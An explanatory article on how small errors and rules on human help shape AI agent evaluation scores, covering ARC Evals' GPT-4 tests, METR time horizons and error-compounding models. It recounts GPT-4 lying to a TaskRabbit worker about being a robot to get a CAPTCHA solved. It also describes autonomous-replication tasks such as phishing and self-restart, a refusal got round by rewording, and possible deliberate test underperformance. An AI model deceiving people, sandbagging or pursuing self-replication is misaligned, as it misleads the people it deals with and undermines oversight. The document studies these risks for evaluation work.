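# Nearly finishing and finishing alone: how small failures and rules on human help shape the measured success of AI agents

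## What is the difference between doing most of a task and finishing it alone?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or using a browser, over many steps. Developers, safety researchers and prospective customers test agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. On long tasks, an agent often does most of the work correctly and then fails on something trivial, such as losing a password or never starting a program it has correctly installed. The score then depends on the evaluator's rule about human help. The attempt is a failure if nobody is allowed to step in, but if a person is allowed to provide a new password, the agent may well finish the task and the attempt counts as a success.

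An agent achieves end-to-end success when it reaches the task's final goal with no human help after the start. Partial completion means it did some of the required parts but did not reach the goal. It may have fallen short because of a serious lack of ability or because one line was missing from a file, and the number of completed steps doesn't show which.

### The parts of a test

On its own, a language model only produces text. A separate program, called the scaffold, sends it the instructions, reads the reply, runs any action it contains and returns the result. If the model writes a command to list the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command and adds the list to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks many scaffolds shorten or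 drop older parts of the history, and the agent can lose information it had earlier.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls the scaffold an "agent harness". It stresses that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out delegated work, adds that a score also depends on the surrounding computer environment and the checking procedure. A success rate therefore measures all of these together, and it can change even when the model has not.

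A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators usually do several. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the model's text, its actions and their results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that transcripts of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (fragments of words). That is too much to read by hand. Evaluators at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use AI tools to search transcripts for faults in the measurement, as they discuss in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

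An intervention is anything a person does during a run that changes the agent's situation or what it does next, such as restarting a crashed machine or giving a hint. Opening an email account for the agent before the run starts counts as preparation instead.

A person or program then has to score the run. The strictest common method checks the final state of the environment and records a pass or a fail. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message announces a booking. The grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Such checks are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but they can be too rigid. One automatic grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 followed by more digits.

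A second method is partial credit, in which the evaluator divides the task into intermediate milestones and scores each one. Anthropic's engineers recommend this for tasks with several components. They argue that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. In the third method, people judge each run against written criteria. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) had people class each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Evaluators now often have another language model do the grading and compare a sample of its marks with those of people.

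### One run, four results

In a hypothetical example, a village library wants an agent to make a one-page website with its opening hours and a photograph of the building. The agent receives the hours, the photograph, an email account and a computer with a browser. The evaluator's checklist has ten steps: read the brief, open an account with a web host, choose an address, write the text, lay out the page, shrink the photograph, add a description of it for blind readers, test the links, check the page on a phone-sized screen, and log in to the host and publish.

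At the second step the agent opens the account, makes up a strong password and saves it in a temporary folder, although the evaluator had warned in the instructions that the computer empties this folder every hour. By the time the page is ready, the folder is empty, the scaffold has dropped the early part of the history, and the host has logged the agent out. The agent searches three other folders for the password and makes two guesses, but does not try the "forgot password" link. It then reports that the page is complete. The page is laid out correctly, but it is only on a test computer, where the library's readers will not see it.

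A similar lapse occurred when Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish a real phone app. At one point, the agent could not find credentials they had already given it.

| Rule | What a person does | Result on record |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | Failure |
| Help only with faults in the test equipment | Reads the transcript, finds the equipment in order, leaves the run alone | Failure, charged to the agent |
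| Any small fix allowed | Resets the password and gives the agent the new one | Success, with one intervention |
| Partial credit | Marks each step on the checklist | 90% |

If no one helps the agent, a program visits the address, finds nothing there and records a failure, the same mark an agent would get if it never opened the brief.

The equipment rule happens to give the same result here, but only after someone checks what caused the failure. The rule lets a person repair whatever the evaluator's side broke, such as a browser tool that crashes, a missing file, or a time limit accidentally set too low. Here the computer emptied the folder exactly as the instructions said it would, so the run still counts as a failure. If the evaluator had forgotten to include that warning, the agent's choice would have been reasonable given the information it had. There would then be a good case for restoring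 the password and letting the run continue, even though the agent's actions would be the same.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists three ways to handle failures that evaluators judge easy to correct. Evaluators can patch the problem and let the agent continue, fix the cause and run the task again, or count the run as a success. The last option is the quickest but requires the most assumptions, because nobody has seen the agent carry out step ten, and the host might have asked for a phone number or refused the photograph. If a person resets the password, that is an avoidable intervention, meaning one that a competent agent in the same position would not have needed. Having a person pass a check that the host reserves for humans would also be an intervention, but hardly an avoidable one.

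The 90% depends on the evaluator's choice to give every step the same weight. If publication carried half the marks and the other nine steps shared the rest, the run would score 50%. The weighting can also determine whether a run passes. *AgencyBench* (2026), a collection of long tasks for agents, counts a score of 60% or more as a pass, so the library's unpublished page would pass with equal weights and fail with the heavier weight on publication. The scoring guide in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a label, "Partial Workflow", that fits the library run better than any percentage does. It covers runs in which the agent got some steps right but missed a critical one.

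### Three claims that a score may support

All four results are valid, but each becomes misleading when someone uses it as evidence for a claim it does not bear on. There are at least three such claims to distinguish: that the agent can finish alone, that the model has the ability under favourable conditions, and that the agent is useful to a person who checks its work. An evaluator should decide which claim to test before choosing a rule. The draft US guidance that CAISI announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise starts with defining the evaluation's objective.

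The claim that an agent can finish a task alone is about a particular model in a particular scaffold, and the no-help rule tests it directly. Repairing broken test equipment is compatible with the claim, as long as the agent would not meet the same fault in real use. A firm that wants to leave an agent working overnight needs the claim to be true. A safety researcher worried about an agent that keeps itself running without people, the worry behind Kinniment and colleagues' tests, needs to know whether it is true. The lost password matters to both, because working alone for a day includes keeping hold of one's credentials, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to lose them.

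A single unaided success does not prove much either. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Someone who needs one good web page can try again, but a business whose customers use the agent every day cannot rely on retries.

The second claim is about what the model could do under favourable conditions, with good tools, an ample budget and someone to clear incidental obstacles. Evaluators call the work of bringing out that ability elicitation. METR gives several reasons for counting this ability when judging risk, even if the agent did not show it in the test. People may train the model further or write better instructions for it after the test, particularly if its developer publishes it or a thief steals it. A model in wide use will have many users, who will try many approaches.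 A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping most of the ability, which is harder to get away with if the evaluators actively try to make the model succeed.

The library page is a mild example. Suppose an official concludes from the no-help result that AI agents cannot yet put up websites by themselves. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent where to keep passwords, might make that conclusion outdated the same day. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that what agents can do today only with support may soon be widespread, so near-success is an early warning. In their own case, where a spammer would have to solve the setup problems only once, they warned Apple that its app store might soon face a flood of automated submissions.

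METR acknowledges that correcting failures during a test inflates the estimate if the evaluators wrongly treat a failure as trivial. Resetting the password shows that the agent can publish once it has a working login, but not that it can keep track of information over a long stretch of work. If the test is meant to measure that second ability, the person who reset the password did part of the tested work for the agent. Further runs with the extra sentence in the instructions would help show whether the failure was trivial. If the agent then finishes reliably, it probably was. If the agent keeps the password but loses the web address, and then the photograph, the problem is broader than one badly chosen folder.

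Someone who will check the agent's work, like the librarian, cares instead about how much time and trouble it saves. If the page would take four hours to make by hand, and the librarian spends fifteen minutes checking the agent's version and two resetting the password, the agent has saved three hours and forty-three minutes. The no-help rule still scores this run as a failure. The saving depends on the librarian checking the page, though. The agent reported at the end that the page was complete, and a librarian who believes it may print two hundred posters with an address that doesn't work.

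An agent's usefulness therefore depends on the checking it needs as much as on the work it does. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for long-lived personal agents, includes the principle that an assessment should weigh the value an agent delivers together with the burden of overseeing it, including how often the person must step in, how long supervision takes and how hard the decisions are. Partial credit is a poor substitute because an agent that completes nine of ten steps scores 90% whether the tenth takes the librarian two minutes or requires a specialist.

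A solution that passes a test without human help may also turn out not to be useful. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding on SWE-bench, a widely used test in which agents repair real software, that the people who maintain the software would not accept half of the solutions that pass. The paper also points out that failures differ in severity. Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same mark to a coding agent that stops on a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project, though the user can quickly correct the first error and may lose a lot of work to the second.

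## What happened when evaluators stopped fixing small errors?

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. At first, the team allowed its staff to help an agent that got stuck for a seemingly trivial reason. In its first public report, later that year, it no longer allowed this. The team published records of its work under both rules.

In both rounds, the team looked for what it calls autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an agent's ability to acquire resources such as money and computing power, copy itself, and cope with new obstacles. An agent that needs a person to rescue it every few hours does not have this ability, even if it does the rest of its work well.

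### The TaskRabbit run

For the early tests, the team connected GPT-4 to a simple loop that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this setup. One well-known run involved CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles websites use to try to keep programs out. The agent could not solve them because it could not process images. A service called 2Captcha solves them for a fee, but opening an account there requires solving one first.

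The redacted transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the staff supplied. Their instructions explained the problem and gave the solution, hiring a person to open the 2Captcha account. They named TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, and gave the agent a login. They also gave it a false name (Mary Brown), an email account, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher read the agent's commands, carried them out on the real website, and sent back the contents of each page as text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

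Within that arrangement, the agent wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker from a list and sent over an email address and password for the new account. The worker soon replied that the job was done. The agent tried to log in to check, but was shown another CAPTCHA. Its next written thought was to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the picture either.

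The researcher then replaced that thought with a different one: "I cannot solve Captchas. However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas." (TaskRabbit calls its workers Taskers.) The agent continued as if it had written this itself. It went back to the chat, sent the worker a screenshot, entered the answer on the login page and got a second puzzle. When it returned to the chat, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment.

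The worker solved the second puzzle too. Before using the answer, the agent left a five-star review and a 10% tip, and by the time it got back to the login page the puzzle had expired. The researcher did not want to press the worker any further and ended the run before the agent had logged in.

Whether this was a success depends on which goal the evaluator scores. The staff had asked the agent to get someone to open an account and share the credentials, and the worker had reported this done before the researcher's hint and before the lie. The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues from this order of events that the agent had finished its task, and that a fair researcher would have stopped there and tried another run. But the worker's word is the only evidence that the account worked, so the agent was right to check. If the goal was an account the agent could get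 into, the run went wrong twice. The agent forgot that it could not see pictures, and after the researcher corrected that, it took too long to submit the answer and nobody stepped in.

ARC Evals says it helped agents at this stage because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The hint was reasonable for that purpose because it let the team see how the agent would deal with a suspicious stranger. They would not have seen this if the run had ended when a copy of GPT-4 failed at a picture puzzle. Because of the hint, however, the later part of the run does not count as something the agent achieved alone.

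### What the public heard

The version in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* is five short bullet points. The model messages a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, the worker asks the question about robots, the model reasons that it needs an excuse and gives one, and the worker provides the results. OpenAI did not mention the researcher who operated the browser, the sentence the researcher wrote for the agent, or the expired puzzle. It warned elsewhere in the document that its examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks, and reported directly below the story that the team had found the tested versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating autonomously.

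The story spread much more widely than the finding. Vice quoted the system card's description in its coverage. In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that a model had failed a CAPTCHA test, gone to TaskRabbit and duped a human. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls that version "wildly misleading" and contrasts it with the transcript, in which the model had a ready-made account and a false identity. The essay has also had problems with details. It attributes the set-up to OpenAI's researchers, and the magazine had to correct its first description of how people guided the model.

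Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had objected much earlier, in a post that questioned whether GPT-4 had hired and deceived the worker at all. According to the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, Mitchell's complaint was that the model had extensive human support. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) cite Mitchell's post in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a UK AI Security Institute paper that compares research on deceptive AI with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They stress that the researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

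The comparison with apes applies to human help in general. The psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Such unnoticed hints are the worst case for an evaluator, because the animal or agent then gets credit for the trainer's knowledge. ARC Evals at least gave its hint deliberately, and the published transcript shows it in a different colour.

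Summerfield and colleagues also write that nobody can tell whether the researcher encouraged the lie, because the prompts and transcript are not public. This is too strong, since ARC Evals had published the redacted transcript. The hint in it is about whom to ask for help, not about deceiving the worker, and the transcript shows no other edit to the agent's reasoning. However, the staff had given the agent a false human name, which made an honest answer awkward, and the redactions cover the exact wording of some prompts.

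Given this criticism, the run does not support the claim that the model decided by itself to hire a human, but it still mostly supports the claim that the model produced a false and well-chosen excuse when a worker asked an unexpected question. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such episodes, notes the heavy human scaffolding but still treats the tailored lie as a real ability. A reader of the five bullet points could not have separated the two claims, because the bullet points do not record who did what.

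### Forty-eight runs without rescue

Kinniment and colleagues did not include the TaskRabbit run in the results of the team's first public report. For that report, the team wrote twelve tasks meant to vary in difficulty and in the obstacles they posed. It also chose them so that an agent unable to do almost all of them would be unlikely to be capable of autonomous replication.

The first few tasks are short. The agent has to find a password in a computer's files, list the ten most-read BBC news stories, and look up the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election. The next few need more tools or more judgement: setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through a programmable phone service, counting the dogs in an image, and finding two people who recently joined a company and their email addresses. The remaining five are projects. The agent has to install a language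 model on a rented server, write a new language-model agent, make itself restart automatically after a reboot, obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email (phishing), and retrain a model to handle longer texts.

Four agents, which combined versions of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude with scaffolds, attempted each task once, for 48 runs in all. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word fragment, to 0, so that the model always picked the most probable one. This makes a run easier to repeat, but one run per agent and task doesn't show how often the agent would succeed if its approach could vary.

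People could still intervene for three reasons:

- **Risky actions.** Staff simulated steps that might have harmed outsiders. In the phishing task the target was a volunteer, and staff intercepted the agent's emails and played the student's part in any reply.
- **Refusals.** If the model declined to do something, staff could override the refusal, since a model that declines a task gives no evidence about whether it could do it.
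- **Faulty tools.** Staff could correct a tool that did not work as it should.

None of these rescues an agent from its own mistake. ARC Evals explicitly contrasts the new rules, under which nobody helped an agent get unstuck, with the TaskRabbit run. The team made one exception, when it ended a browsing session that had hit a CAPTCHA. It did not solve the puzzle for the agent, but it did make one decision for it.

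In the results table of the report by Kinniment and colleagues, the agents completed 9 of 48 runs, partly completed 3 and did not complete 36. ARC Evals concluded that the agents could do only the easiest tasks, with some progress on harder ones, and that casual users of these models were unlikely to create dangerous autonomous agents. It added that the results put no firm upper limit on what the models could do. One reason for caution is that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, after OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless but not to replicate.

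*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a separate GPT-4 agent, built by a programmer, that attempted nine of the twelve tasks. It completed five, partly completed one and failed three. It set up the Bitcoin wallet, which none of the original four agents had managed, and completed every task that any of them had: the password search, the BBC list, the Wikipedia question and the phone call. The original agents' nine successes were therefore all on those four tasks.

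Human involvement makes this comparison harder to interpret. The programmer could approve, reject or edit each command before it ran, and could edit the results before the agent saw them. The post does not report how often this happened. The agent was also unwilling to search for a user's password, so the programmer reworded the task as a search for information related to an email address. The rewording had the same effect as overriding the refusal, and it may also have changed the difficulty slightly.

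All of these agents were superseded long ago, and the counts are only of historical interest. The agent in the TaskRabbit run could not process images. By June 2026, *HLL* (2026), which tested agents on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, found that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, performed strongly overall on clean web pages but still made errors on a few kinds of puzzle.

### A service that nobody started

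The clearest small failure in the report is in the restart task, where the agent had to write a script that would start it again whenever its virtual machine (a simulated computer on a shared server) restarted. The task matters because an agent that can't restart itself after a reboot needs people to keep it running.

One common way to do this on a server is to use a scheduling service, a background program that holds a list of commands and launches each one at a set time or when the machine starts. An agent can write the script, make it runnable and add a correct line to the list, and still fail because the service is not running. Kinniment and colleagues report that two of the four agents never started the service.

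A person watching could have started the service with one short command. Under the rule for the TaskRabbit run, a researcher might well have typed it, because the agent would have been stuck for a reason that seemed relatively trivial. In METR's later guidelines, a failure is "spurious" if it is easy to fix and does not reflect a model's underlying ability. It is not obvious that this failure qualifies, because the agents could have checked whether the service was running, and that check is a large part of setting up a service. The command would not have guaranteed success either, since a wrong file path in the script would have shown up only when the service tried to run it.

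Other failures in the table are more fundamental. Some agents invented results, and some repeated the same actions in a loop. ARC Evals gives the most detail on the phishing task, where one GPT-4 agent made several errors, some more serious than others. It researched somebody else with the same name as the target and put what it found into the email. It made an unconvincing copy of the login page. Then it kept clicking the wrong element on a hosting company's website, so the page never went online.

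| Failure | Smallest repair | What the repair would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling service not running | Type one command | Whether the agent's script works |
| Clicking the wrong element in a loop | Click the right one | Whether the agent can notice that it is making no progress |
| Research on a namesake | Point out the right person | Whether the agent can check whom it has found |
| Unconvincing login page | Redesign the page | Whether the agent can judge its own work |
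| Invented result | Do the missing work | Whether the agent can do the task at all |

The wrong click is as easy to repair as the scheduling service, and tired people make that mistake too. The loop is more serious because the agent got the same page back each time and did not change its approach. A person who clicks once for the agent removes the obstacle, but the agent still has the same weakness on the next page. When the agent invents results, there is nothing to repair, because it has submitted an answer without doing the work.

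The table therefore does not show that most of the 36 failures were small. A rough calculation also suggests that more lenient scoring of the near misses would not have changed the team's conclusion. If an evaluator had counted the three partly completed runs and the two runs with the idle scheduling service as successes, the total would have been at most 14 of 48 (29%), far short of "almost all" of the tasks.

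### The argument on the forum

When the team announced the report on an online forum, one commenter was surprised that the agents had failed to count the dogs, and tried the task with ordinary ChatGPT. The commenter told ChatGPT that the image was on a server without a graphical display, ran the script it wrote, pasted back any error messages, and got reasonable results. In about twenty minutes, the commenter also got a publicly available browser agent to find the email addresses of two people who had joined a former employer within seven months. Based on these trials, the commenter thought a moderately technical person could piece together a solution to nearly all of the twelve tasks with public models.

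A member of the ARC Evals team replied that the report did not claim GPT-4 was unable to count dogs. The four example agents had each failed in a single attempt at temperature 0, but the team had seen other agents succeed or come close. The reply also said that earlier versions of the method had let people fix things that seemed small or inconsequential, while this version did not. In practice, agents could get quite close to finishing and then "get tripped up by very small things". The team member added that being able to solve the pieces of a task is often quite different from completing the whole task alone.

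The commenter accepted this as a fair account of the method but objected to the method itself. It tested whether one particular agent would definitely do the task, while the commenter thought the important question was whether any agent could ever do it, given a reasonable number of tries and reasonable assistance. The commenter argued that nobody should expect a dangerous ability to appear first in ARC Evals' own agent at temperature 0. For example, an engineer might use a model to improve that same model, and the result would matter even if the model had not done every step by itself.

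The number of tries matters. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five will usually fail a single test, but it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs (1 − 0.8⁵). Retries have a downside in the real world, where a clumsy phishing email can put the victim on guard, but almost none when the task is counting dogs.

Assistance is harder to deal with, as the commenter's own experiment shows. Pasting error messages back into ChatGPT is very light help, since a scaffold can do it automatically. But the commenter also chose how to describe the problem, ran the script, and decided when the answer was good enough. If that much help is allowed, slightly more could be too, such as a hint like the one in the TaskRabbit run or the command that starts the scheduling service. With enough help, any agent completes any task that its helper can do. The commenter's question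 therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies how much assistance is reasonable, which nobody in the exchange did.

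## Why can one small failure sink a long task?

The forum exchange didn't settle how much help is reasonable. One way to do so is to allow a fixed number of small fixes per run. A simple model of a long task then shows how much each fix helps.

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right and never repairs an error. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it finishes the task with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps at 98% each, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The agent makes only one error per run on average, but it fails about 64% of runs because any error fails the run.

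### What recovery and human fixes add

Agents do notice some of their own errors. The agent that lost its password in the library example could have recovered by using the "forgot password" link. If an agent gets a step right at first with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, the reliability of each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. An agent that is right 98% of the time and repairs half of its errors is therefore 99% reliable per step and finishes 61% of its 50-step runs. With the same initial error rate, an agent that repairs nine errors in ten finishes 90%.

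Now let a person step in up to k times, each time putting the agent where it would have been if it had done the step correctly. The run succeeds as long as it contains no more than k errors, so the chance of success is the sum of the chances of zero errors, one error, and so on up to k:

P(success) = Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × pⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n steps go wrong. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of success, 36.4% of runs contain no error, 37.2% contain exactly one and 18.6% contain exactly two. The agent therefore succeeds in 36% of runs with no fix, 74% with one and 92% with two.

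That agent is merely forgetful. A blocked agent does 49 steps with 99.9% reliability each but has only a 38% chance on the remaining one, because that step needs an idea or a skill the model mostly lacks. Unaided, it also finishes 36% of its runs (0.999⁴⁹ × 0.38). One small fix can repair a rare slip on an easy step but doesn't help with the hard one, so it raises the success rate only to 38%, and further small fixes would not raise it any more.

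An evaluator who knows only the unaided score cannot tell the forgetful agent from the blocked one, but the two need different remedies. A user could get good work from the forgetful agent by checking on it occasionally, and its developer might fix the problem with a better scaffold. The blocked agent needs a better model or a specialist to do the hard step for it.

In this calculation, the person always spots the error and repairs it completely. Starting the idle scheduling service in the restart task might not have been a complete repair.

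### The 50% time horizon

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so researchers need another measure of length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) used the time a skilled person needs. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed people on them, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

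Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. The simple model explains most of this gap. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps an agent can do with success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting each step right. At 98% per step, that gives 34 steps for a success rate of 50% and 11 steps for 80%. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon whatever the reliability per step, because three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed in 0.8³, or 51%, of runs.

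Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the results about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, though without a formal statistical comparison. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

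If the failure rate were constant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would have been 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15. The match was worse for GPT-5, released later in 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, in the forum post series *tdko's Shortform*).

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a new analysis fitted the data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, called the shape. A shape of 1 means a constant risk of failure per minute, and a shape below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. The agents' values clustered around 0.6, which would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes. The value for people was about 0.37, so people are more likely than agents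 to succeed at tasks much longer than their own 50% horizon.

### Does the risk really fall as a task goes on?

The same curve can arise if the risk of failure falls during a task, or if the risk stays constant within every task and some tasks are harder than others. A falling risk would be good news for anyone who leaves agents to work alone, because an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

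Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and thirty minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, that would imply a success rate of about 1% at eight hours. The actual rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier eight-hour tasks. Pooling the results therefore makes the risk of failure appear to fall with task length, although it is constant within each task. Ord had noted this possibility in the first paper.

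Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length do differ this much. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now launches six runs per task. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every run, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

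This also limits what an evaluator can learn from retries. An agent may fail a task every time because one step is beyond the model's ability, as with the blocked agent. But a forgetful agent can also fail every time by repeating the same slip, such as saving its passwords in an unsafe folder. Someone has to read the transcripts or try the small fix to tell the two cases apart.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length, however precise, cannot rule out a risk that rises within tasks. Zhao then compares repeated runs of a shorter task with single runs of a longer one. If the risk per minute is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task of comparable difficulty. If the risk falls over time, the two-hour run should succeed more often, because its second hour is safer than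 a fresh start. If the risk rises, the two one-hour runs should both succeed more often than the two-hour run.

In METR's public data, no model showed statistically clear evidence of a falling risk. The five most capable models in the older of two data releases showed evidence of a rising risk. In the newer release, the result depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured times, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulty does not change with length. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors build up during the work or that longer tasks are harder for agents out of proportion to the extra human time. To tell which, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

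### When errors cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly, yet even the best model in this part of the study made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

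The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial conversation histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. They made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the score for each turn did not penalise them for a wrong starting total. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

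Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn. Current agents generally reason before they act, so the simple model's assumption of constant reliability may fit them better than it fit the models that failed this test.

But an agent on a real task still has to build on its earlier work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down, describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong identifier, stays in the agent's tables, code or notes. Later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the final output can be internally consistent but completely wrong. Careful reasoning in those later steps does not help much if the agent has no reason to doubt its earlier work.

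The value of a human fix changes when errors depend on one another. *World Model Science* (2026) reports that agents' errors cluster in time and form cascades of limited length. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent with 50 steps and a 2% error rate always makes errors in threes. Its unaided success rate rises from 36% to about 72%, because the same number of errors now falls in fewer runs. One human fix raises the rate to about 96% if it repairs the cause as soon as the first error appears, but leaves it at 72% if it corrects only one visible error of the three.

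The timing and kind of fixes therefore matter, as well as their number. Correcting the table at step 3 may prevent a dozen later errors, while correcting the total in the final report leaves the faulty table in place. If a model is prone to self-conditioning, removing the error from its history may also help. The researcher in the TaskRabbit run did this by replacing the agent's mistaken thought.

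Evidence on recovery is less complete. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to correct themselves, cites a test in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. If so, an evaluator who plants errors and counts how many the agent spots would overestimate r. Recovery has still been improving. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The running-total experiment does not capture this improvement in recovery, because its task score counts a run as failed after any error, even one the model later corrects.

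### Why steady progress can look sudden

If success requires every step, the score responds very unevenly to improvement. This table gives the chance of finishing a 50-step task under the simple model:

| Reliability per step | No fix | One fix | Two fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 54% |
| 98% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 99% | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

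Raising an agent's reliability from 90% to 95% halves its errors, but it still fails almost every unaided run. With a further increase to 98%, it succeeds in more than one run in three. People who follow only the unaided score may conclude that the ability appeared suddenly after a long period without progress.

Researchers had a similar dispute about language models before agents were common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of the chosen metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match showed sharp jumps, while the probability the model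 gave to each correct piece of text improved smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) puts the argument in the same form as the step model and notes that a metric like xⁿ makes steady growth in x look abrupt, especially with only a few models on the graph. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 90%, its share of fully correct five-digit answers rises from 8% to 59%.

Others disputed that the jumps had been explained away. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objected to the smooth measures because a model can give the right option on a multiple-choice question a higher probability without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. They found abilities that appeared only once a model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, and the jump remained when they used continuous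 measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also denies that the jumps "evaporate" and lists tasks where it finds that they persist, including modular arithmetic and some translation.

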